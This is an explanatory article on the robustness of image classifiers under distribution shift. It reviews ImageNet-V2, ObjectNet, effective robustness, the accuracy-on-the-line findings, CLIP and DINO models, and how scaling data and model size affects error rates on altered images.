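# Robustness of image classifiers to unfamiliar images, and how to choose test data that exposes their failures

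## What image classifiers learn and how they fail on unfamiliar images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its answers fit a large collection of example images, called the training set. Given a new image, the network computes a score for every label on its list and returns the one with the highest score. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still labels images correctly when they are unlike those in its training set, such as sketches, blurred photographs, objects seen from odd angles, or deliberately altered pictures. Researchers have known for over a decade that otherwise excellent classifiers can fail on such images. How badly they seem to fail depends heavily on the choice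 of test images.

Image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a database of labelled web photographs. The name usually refers to the subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, which has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds) and contains 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. The organisers typed class names into image search engines, in English and several other languages, and paid crowd workers to check that each picture showed the right thing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier's highest-scoring class matches the label; random guessing would score 0.1%. Because the organisers kept the test labels secret, published figures for "ImageNet accuracy" usually refer to the validation images.

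The organisers gathered the validation and test images by the same method as the training images. This makes the test score useful, because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a fixed classifier's accuracy on new images is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole population from which those images come. But ImageNet's population is roughly what search engines returned for 1,000 nouns around 2010, so a score on it does not guarantee accuracy on cartoons or security-camera footage. The textbook gives the example of a company that trains a roadside detector for self-driving cars on scenes from a game engine. The detector does very well on test scenes from the same engine but fails badly in a real car, because the engine drew every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned the texture.

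Test images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from a source unlike the training source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms make sense only relative to a stated training set. A pencil sketch is OOD for a network trained on ImageNet photographs but may be ID for one trained on a few billion pictures from the web.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Write X for an image and Y for its label. A source of labelled images is then a joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors into P(X), how often each image turns up, and P(Y|X), the label that goes with it. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in testing or use. The kind that matters most for image classifiers is covariate shift:

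$$P_{train}(X) \neq P_{test}(X), \qquad P_{train}(Y|X) = P_{test}(Y|X)$$

The kinds of images a classifier receives can change after training even though the correct label for any given image stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them, which should still be labeled as cats and dogs.

Other shifts involve the labels. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when cows become rarer but look the same. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, and so P(Y|X) changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks. The term "semantic shift" is used inconsistently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use it for images of classes absent from the training set, while the survey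 *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relationship between input and label, which is closer to concept shift.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with the kinds of shift that occur in real use, instead groups shifts by domain, such as the region shown in a satellite image. In domain generalisation, the test domains are all new. In subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions, so a classifier that is weak on a rare domain becomes less accurate overall when that domain becomes common.

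The problem has no solution unless the shift is restricted in some way. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the images stayed the same, no classifier could anticipate the change, because nothing in the images would indicate it. Every claim of robustness therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about what may vary.

"Robustness" also refers to three different abilities. A classifier may have to recognise a known object in an unfamiliar image, notice that an image shows nothing on its list, or withstand adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so that the classifier errs while people still see the right answer. The first and third are the subject here. The second is a separate field, and Li and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers are the wrong tool for it, because a network that has only learned to separate cats from dogs must call an aeroplane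 one or the other, and may do so with confidence. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used its internal features to identify dogs as unknown objects, it scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The border between the two fields is not sharp. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that leave the task without a sensible answer. The classifier should flag images with such artefacts, but there is no agreed point at which a shift becomes severe enough to flag.

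### Shortcuts

Covariate shift can cause errors even though the right answers have not changed, because a network can get the training images right for the wrong reasons. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test images that resemble the training set but fails on images that differ from it systematically. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals.

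In their toy experiment, the training images always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once stars and moons could appear in each other's places. At least three rules fit the original data: the object's shape, its number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and its location. Testing on more images with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

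A more natural example is a classifier that has to separate cows from camels, with equally many of each. In the training set, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 5% on sand, and the proportions are reversed for camels. We can compare three classifiers on an ordinary test set with the same proportions and on a set of cows at a beach. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other figures.

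| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Cows at a beach |
|---|---|---|
| Background only: grass means cow, sand means camel | 95% | 0% |
| Mixed: always right on a typical background, right on 40% of the rest | 97% | 40% |
| Shape only, with some mistakes: right on 93% of images everywhere | 93% | 93% |

The mixed classifier scores 97% on the ordinary test because its accuracy is 100% on 95% of the images and 40% on the rest. Its 60-point weakness on that 5% lowers its overall score by only three points. Anyone choosing by the ordinary test would pick the mixed classifier and rank last the only one that handles beaches.

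The example also shows how a shift can leave P(Y|X) unchanged and still make a classifier fail badly. The label is as certain as ever given the whole image, since the animal is plainly a cow. But the background now predicts a different label, because 5% of the animals on sand were cows in training and all of them are in the beach set. A classifier that relies on the background therefore uses a relationship that no longer holds.

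Classifiers can learn to rely on the background even when shape is enough to get every training image right, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They split handwritten digits into two classes, zero to four and five to nine, in a representation where a linear classifier could separate the two perfectly, and added one number to stand in for background colour. The more closely that number tracked the class in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the link at test time. They trace this to two imbalances. The first is geometric. A classifier that relies on the background for most images needs only a small correction to fit the few exceptions, which is easier than fitting every image by shape. The second is statistical. Typical images dominate the early steps of training, and the reliance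 on background they create takes very long to wear off.

In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) used 9,600 celebrity photographs to test how six networks classified gender, treating hair colour as irrelevant. When the test faces had hair colours missing from the training set, average accuracy fell from 97.85% to 87.81%. When the training faces tied hair colour to gender and the test faces changed the pairing, it fell from 99.13% to 28.34%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the networks were evidently relying on hair colour. Accuracy on the ordinary, in-distribution test was also a poor guide to how the networks ranked on the shifted faces. The network with the lowest in-distribution accuracy, 98.70%, came second on the shifted faces, while the one with the highest, 99.80%, came second to last.

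The experiment used small, old networks and a test designed to provoke this failure, and Hu and colleagues note that earlier work had found ID and OOD rankings to agree. Still, it shows that the rankings do not always agree. Geirhos and colleagues went further, arguing that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset simply grows. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2020, but training sets have since become much larger.

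### Average-case and worst-case error

Standard training minimises average error, and top-1 accuracy reports an average too. For a classifier h and a distribution D of labelled images, the average error is the probability of a wrong answer on a random draw:

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y]$$

The alternative is to fix a set $\mathbb{D}$ of distributions that the classifier might face and report the error on the worst of them, $\max_{D\in\mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$. Nagarajan and colleagues define the ideal classifier as the one that minimizes this maximum. They call the features it uses, such as the shape of the animal, invariant and the rest, such as the background, spurious. This definition is useful because it makes "spurious" depend on $\mathbb{D}$. If cows always appeared on grass in every distribution in $\mathbb{D}$, grass would be a good feature for recognizing them.

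In the cow example, the mixed classifier has an average error of 3%, but its error on the worst of the four combinations of animal and background is 60%. The worst-case figure is useful because the error on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed 60% however the proportions change. *WILDS* typically judges models by their worst domain for this sort of reason. The drawback is that the worst case may rarely occur.

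To measure robustness to an attacker, researchers apply the most damaging alteration from a permitted set to each image, then average the classifier's results over the images. Geirhos and colleagues describe such attacks as tests on worst-case out-of-distribution data specific to one model. The score also depends heavily on the permitted set. If every change is allowed, any classifier scores zero, because the attacker can paint over the object. An average over a realistic sample is useful for a wildlife camera that photographs whatever walks past, but it is of little use for a filter that people are trying to get pictures through, because they will not send a random sample.

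### Three ways of training

Which images count as unfamiliar depends on the training data, which has changed greatly. In supervised training, every image has a class label. ImageNet has 1.28 million labeled images, while JFT, a private Google collection, grew from 300 million to between 3 and 4 billion (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025).

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two networks together, one to turn images into lists of numbers (vectors) and the other to do the same for text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, the text network turns each class name into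 a vector, and CLIP picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP therefore needs no fixed list of classes. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Self-supervised models train without labels or captions. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 142 million images, which they selected from a pool of 1.2 billion by their similarity to ImageNet and other curated collections. A "student" network receives a crop of an image, or a version with patches hidden, and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different crop or the same patches uncovered. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student's own past versions. The trained network outputs a description of the image rather than a class, so researchers usually freeze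 it and train a simple linear classifier on top with ImageNet labels, which can reintroduce shortcuts. DINOv3, from 2025, uses 1.689 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, alongside smaller curated sets. Researchers have also begun to combine self-supervision with caption matching. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one image network on both at once.

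Even for newer models, ImageNet accuracy is not a safe guide to accuracy on other test sets. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and measured 87.3% for DINOv2 and 88.4% for DINOv3 on the validation images. On ObjectNet, a test set that deliberately varies background, rotation and viewpoint, they scored 66.4% and 79.0%, so the gap grew from about one point to nearly thirteen. Any better classifier would gain some of that, and researchers call the gain beyond it effective robustness.

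## Comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

A high OOD score may mean only that a model is good at recognising objects in general. To find out whether it is also robust, researchers plot the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy and look for models with higher OOD accuracy than others with similar ID accuracy. This practice grew out of an attempt to make a second ImageNet test set as similar to the first as possible.

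### ImageNet-V2

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images, so some of the reported progress may have held only for those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, ImageNet-V2. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's organisers had done, kept to uploads from around the same years, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

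Most models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way, so bad luck can't be the reason. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicted the new scores well (in percent):

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The slope is above one, so the latest and most heavily tuned models lost slightly less accuracy than the others. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and suspected that the crowd workers were part of the reason.

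Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and clicked on those that showed a given class. The share of workers who click on an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues chose images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images. They built two other sets from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
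|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (ImageNet-V2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The original images averaged only 71% in the same exercise, so it was puzzling that ImageNet-V2 was harder.

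*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The original images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and many were poor. A candidate that scored 75% was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre picture that its ten workers happened to judge favorably. The paper compares this to flipping rigged coins, which always land heads, and fair coins ten times each. If you keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, they match the rigged coins on those flips, but on the next ten they will probably land heads only about half the time.

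When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, an average of 85.2% agreed with the label for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-V2 images. After correcting for the remaining noise in these rates, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy were still unexplained. The slope of the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy also fell, from 1.13 for their group of models to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there was no longer clear evidence that later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. This weakens the argument against overfitting to the original test set, but it is not evidence of overfitting.

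Most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 came from images that people also found less clear, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that classifiers fail when the test data has barely changed. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets still held after the correction, and it turned out to be the more useful finding.

### ObjectNet

Unlike Recht and colleagues, who tried to keep everything the same, Barbu and colleagues deliberately varied how objects appeared in ObjectNet, released in 2019. They had crowd workers take new photographs at home instead of collecting existing ones, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. Photographs on the web tend to show an object in its usual place and from its usual side. Choosing the instructions at random disrupts these regularities, which a classifier can otherwise use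 as shortcuts.

ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares accuracy on the two datasets using just those classes. The paper also mentions a critic who found possible labelling problems in ObjectNet but still saw a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

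### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and needed a fair way to compare models of different quality. In their example, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on a shifted one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. It therefore ranks higher by accuracy on the shifted test but lower by the size of the drop.

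Their solution was to ask what an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would score. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet alone and without any special technique for robustness, and fitted a baseline function β that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{ID}(f))$$

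Suppose a model scores 80% on the ID test and 68% on the OOD test, and the baseline predicts an OOD score of 60% for models with that ID accuracy. Its effective robustness is 68 − 60 = +8 points. If it had scored 60% on the OOD test, its effective robustness would be zero, even though its accuracy would have dropped 20 points between the two tests. A model with zero effective robustness can still be very fragile, because the measure only compares it with other models with the same ID accuracy.

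A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. If a technique lowers ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy a little, the model moves left on the graph and ends up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. On a test of nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points above the line. But the same training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

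Most robustness techniques of the time added little effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. Effective robustness on artificial tests was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Among models other than the standard ones, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some models trained on much more data did rise above the line, but the largest gain on ImageNet-V2 among the more accurate ones was 2.1 points.

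### Accuracy on the line and the probit scale

All of this depends on a good baseline. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds on more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more images from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

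The line is straightest on a stretched scale. Accuracy can't go above 100%, and a point gained near the top is worth more than one in the middle: going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of them. The probit scale allows for this. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z that gives that share, written Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 50% to 84% counts the same as the step from 84% to 97.7%. The baseline is then

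$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + v$$

with a slope u and an offset v that depend on the pair of test sets. On this scale the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on ImageNet-V2, and for 98.4% between 162 models on satellite images taken in later years.

Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale and converts an accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)). The choice of scale hardly matters. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a line fitted to ImageNet models accounts for 98.4% of the variation with unscaled accuracies, 99.5% with probits and 99.6% with logits.

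Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model, which they say should not be taken as the true explanation. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy on that set works out as

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

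The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on any test set, so the probits on any two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the second set is harder but its difficulties are equally spread out, the line has a slope of one and lies below the line of equal accuracy. In this model, images have the same order of difficulty for every classifier. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would have a different order, so its accuracies could fall off the line.

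*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) gives a more general explanation that also relies on models making similar mistakes. Accuracies fall on a line if the shift does not change the mix of images too much and weaker models rarely get right what stronger ones get wrong. On ImageNet-V2, two line segments on the ordinary scale fit about as well as one line on the probit scale, so the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence. The baseline is best treated as a description of past models rather than a rule that new models must follow.

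The trend line for ordinary models can still give a rough estimate of how much of DINOv3's gain over DINOv2 on ObjectNet was to be expected. DINOv3 gained about one point on ImageNet. If the line had a slope of one on the probit scale, that gain would predict a rise on ObjectNet from 66.4% to about 68%. A slope of two would predict about 70%. DINOv3 reached 79.0%, so by this estimate most of its gain is effective robustness.

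### CLIP and the choice of ID test

In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP stood far above the line, but how far depended on the test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that were trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. These versions were almost 40 points above an ImageNet baseline on sketches but less than five points above it on ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues had earlier tested two of the original CLIP models on a remake of CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures in ten classes, and found them only slightly above the line.

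CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, and in 2022 Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. They trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet pictures with the captions that Flickr users had originally written. These models did not rise above the line, so neither the captions nor the objective of matching images to text was enough. They also trained ordinary classifiers on captioned web photographs, using the captions only to assign class labels. These classifiers were about as robust as CLIP models trained on the same photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images made the difference.

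Which models look more robust can depend on the choice of ID test. ImageNet is the ID test for a model trained on ImageNet, but CLIP had never trained on it. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the graph's horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score lower on images from another model's training source. That lowers the OOD accuracy the baseline predicts for it, so its actual OOD accuracy looks better by comparison.

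They proposed using both ID tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}(\beta) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

For OpenCLIP trained on LAION, most of the effective robustness disappeared.

| OOD test | Points above an ImageNet-only baseline | Points above a baseline from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
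| ImageNet-V2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 6.9 | −1.4 |

The plane also predicted better than the single line. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two, the plane accounted for 98% of the variation on ImageNet-R, compared with 22% for the line.

CLIP is still just as accurate on sketches, and someone who needs to classify them should care about that accuracy, not the baseline. Shi and colleagues undermine the idea that CLIP's way of training makes it more robust than its accuracy on familiar images would predict. They agree with Fang and colleagues that data is important, but the two groups disagree about whether to call the result effective robustness.

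The new measure requires knowing what a model trained on, so it can't easily be applied to the original CLIP, whose training data are private. The LAION test images come from the open web, which has many drawings, so accuracy on them may already partly reflect the ability to recognize drawings, which ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether tests like ImageNet-Sketch are still OOD for models trained on web data. The same doubt applies to DINOv3, whose training images come mostly from Instagram, so the estimate of its effective robustness above is also uncertain.

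### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, the models' ID and OOD accuracies don't fall along a line, even when all the models have the same training set. Miller and colleagues found this in Camelyon17, a medical dataset in WILDS. The task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

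Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear pattern, with a line accounting for only 44% of the variation. The figure rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs. The kind of shift evidently matters as well as its size. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) varied the training algorithm and its settings across many datasets, and also found that the points do not always form a line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation between accuracy on different subgroups of a dataset stays curved on the probit scale when the data contain shortcuts.

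Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher ID accuracy were slightly less accurate on images from the new hospital. They then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies and clearly showed that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

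A shortcut can cause this decline in OOD accuracy, because relying on it more raises a classifier's accuracy on the ID images and lowers it on the OOD ones. Earlier studies could miss the effect because they compared fully trained models of many designs. When Teney and colleagues kept only the normally trained layers that had completed all ten training passes, and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the points spread vertically and no longer showed the decline.

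They also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, is an artificial set whose test images reverse the usual link between bird and background, so an inverse relation there is unsurprising. Camelyon17 is stronger evidence because its shift comes from real differences between hospitals. Even there, the decline among normally trained versions covers a narrow range of ID accuracy, and the clearest evidence comes from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. These results don't overturn the broad trend across hundreds of ImageNet models, but they do matter when developers decide when to stop training or which of several near-identical versions to keep. Developers usually choose by ID accuracy, and on data like Camelyon17 they would discard the version that is most accurate on images from a new hospital.

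### ImageNet rankings and scientific images

Most of the graphs discussed so far compare accuracy on different sets of everyday photographs. *BioBench* (Stevens, November 2025) tested whether ImageNet accuracy still helps in choosing a model for ecology. Stevens evaluated 46 pretrained models on nine tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope, pressed plants in museum collections and animals photographed by automatic cameras. For each task, he froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its output.

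ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average scores on the ecology tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 across all the models and 0.42 among those that scored above 75% on ImageNet. For example, BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model trained on pictures of living things, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and DINOv2 scored 86.7%, but both averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks. AIMv2, a general-purpose model that also scored 86.7% on ImageNet, averaged 36.9.

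Stevens estimates that in about 30% of pairs of stronger models, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse for ecology. This figure is approximate because he calculates it from the rank correlation using a formula that strictly applies to a different kind of correlation. The correlation's fall from 0.55 to 0.42 is also uncertain. The lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, and another passage of the paper gives the fall as 0.82 to 0.55. Some decline is expected anyway when only models with similar scores remain, because small differences are harder to rank.

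The weak overall correlation is better established, but it doesn't measure effective robustness. The models had to learn new labels for each task, so the scores reflect how useful their features are for ecology, not how well a finished ImageNet classifier classifies unfamiliar images. ImageNet accuracy still has some value here. SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the best models from each family (88.9%) and also the highest ecology average (43.5). But when choosing between two good models to sort plankton, a few hundred labelled plankton images would be a better guide than a difference of a point or two on ImageNet.

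## What larger training sets and larger models have changed

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts rarely disappear as a dataset grows. ImageNet was still the usual training set then, and some models now learn from more than ten thousand times as many images. Larger training sets and larger models have made classifiers considerably more robust on average, but do not guarantee robustness. Some models that learned from billions of images do worse than others that learned from a few million, and a model trained on a huge dataset can lose most of its robustness after a little further training on a small one.

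### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

The widest recent comparison is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They took 36 existing models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and tested them on six kinds of altered or unusual image:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
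- a semi-transparent pattern of circles laid over the picture, at four strengths;
- semi-transparent grids of coloured polygons, in seven versions;
- 2,055 objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or patterned backgrounds;
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of 19 corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths;
- ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

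They scored the models by attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified after an alteration. If S is the set of images that a classifier C labels correctly and A is the alteration, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[C(A(x)) \neq y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each altered image x whose predicted label differs from its true label y. A model that gets 80 of 100 images right, and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong once they are altered, has an ASR of 25%.

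The paintings in ImageNet-R are not altered copies of particular photographs, so there are no original pictures to check. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, Zimmerli and colleagues instead divided the drop in accuracy by the accuracy on ordinary images. This estimate is slightly too low because an alteration sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If the alteration in the example also corrected two of the 20 original mistakes, accuracy would fall from 80% to 62%, and the estimate would be 22.5% instead of 25%. On 19 alterations for which they could compute both figures, the estimate was 3.1 percentage points too low on average.

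A model's overall ASR is the unweighted average of its six category scores, so the two kinds of mask account for a third of the weight. The models' scores also differ most on the masks. ResNet-50 has an ASR of 7% for the colour changes and over 80% for each kind of mask.

Zimmerli and colleagues call all these alterations attacks, but nobody optimised them against the individual models. The colour changes were random, and every model faced the same masks, backgrounds and corruptions. An attacker who could keep adjusting a picture until one particular classifier failed would do much more damage. A low ASR here is therefore evidence that a model copes with strange-looking images, and says little about how it would hold up against an opponent. (Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that scale also helps small-image classifiers trained against optimised attacks, up to a plateau.)

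### The effect of more data

Across the 36 models, the best-fitting relation between ASR, in percent, and the number of training images was

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

For 1.2 million images, the logarithm is 6.08, which gives an ASR of about 36%. For 22 billion, it is 10.34, which gives about 23%. An 18,000-fold increase in data therefore corresponds to a drop of about 13 points. Because the relation is logarithmic, each doubling of the training set corresponds to a drop of about one point, whether it adds a million images or ten billion.

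Many models are far from this line. DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, learned from 142 million images. The formula predicts an ASR of about 30% for that many images, but the measured ASR was 10.3%, the lowest of all. SwinV2-L, a supervised network with only 14 million training images, had an ASR of 16.8%, against a predicted 33%. PaliGemma, a model for images and text with the largest training set in the comparison, did worse than predicted. Its six category scores average 32%, against a predicted 23%.

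Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to careful selection of its training images, and conclude that quality can matter more than quantity. They may be right, but "quality" here partly means similarity to ImageNet, which helped guide the selection of DINOv2's images and supplied the photographs for five of the six tests. DINOv2's final layer was also trained on ImageNet labels, whereas the CLIP models were given only the class names. The order changes on ImageNet-R, the test least like ordinary photographs, where DINOv2-G has an ASR of 17.9% and SigLIP 2, which learned from 22 billion web images and their captions, has 4.0%.

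### Data size against model size

Larger models also did better, and the effect looks much stronger. A separate fit against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gives a fall of 13.4 points for every tenfold increase, or about four points per doubling. But developers tend to train large models on large datasets, so each fit includes some of the effect of the other factor. In this sample, the correlation between model size and dataset size, both on logarithmic scales, is 0.59.

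To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold still lowers ASR by 12.5 points, but increasing the number of images tenfold lowers it by only half a point. Taken at face value, this means more data has almost no effect unless the model also grows. Results from CounterAnimal, a 2024 test with animals on unusual backgrounds, suggest the same for CLIP models.

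The same paper contains evidence that the amount of training data has a larger effect than this. Some of the 36 models differ almost only in the size of the training set, and others almost only in the size of the network. The table shows each difference as the fall in ASR for a tenfold increase in size, based on each model's average score across the six categories.

| Models compared | What grew | ASR | Fall per tenfold increase |
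|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B | Images, 1.2 million to 14 million | 25.4% to 20.1% | 5.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L, MetaCLIP data | Images, 400 million to 2.5 billion | 27.1% to 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B, LAION data | Images, 413 million to 2 billion | 41.9% to 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| DINOv2, S to G | Parameters, 23 million to 1.14 billion | 32.6% to 10.3% | 13.1 points |
| BEiT, B to L | Parameters, 86 million to 307 million | 28.6% to 21.0% | 13.7 points |
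| CLIP, DFN-2B data, B to L | Parameters, 150 million to 428 million | 30.4% to 24.1% | 13.8 points |
| CLIP-EVA02, B to L | Parameters, 150 million to 428 million | 29.7% to 18.5% | 24.5 points |
| ViT with 32-pixel patches, B to L | Parameters, 88 million to 307 million | 40.8% to 39.7% | 2.0 points |

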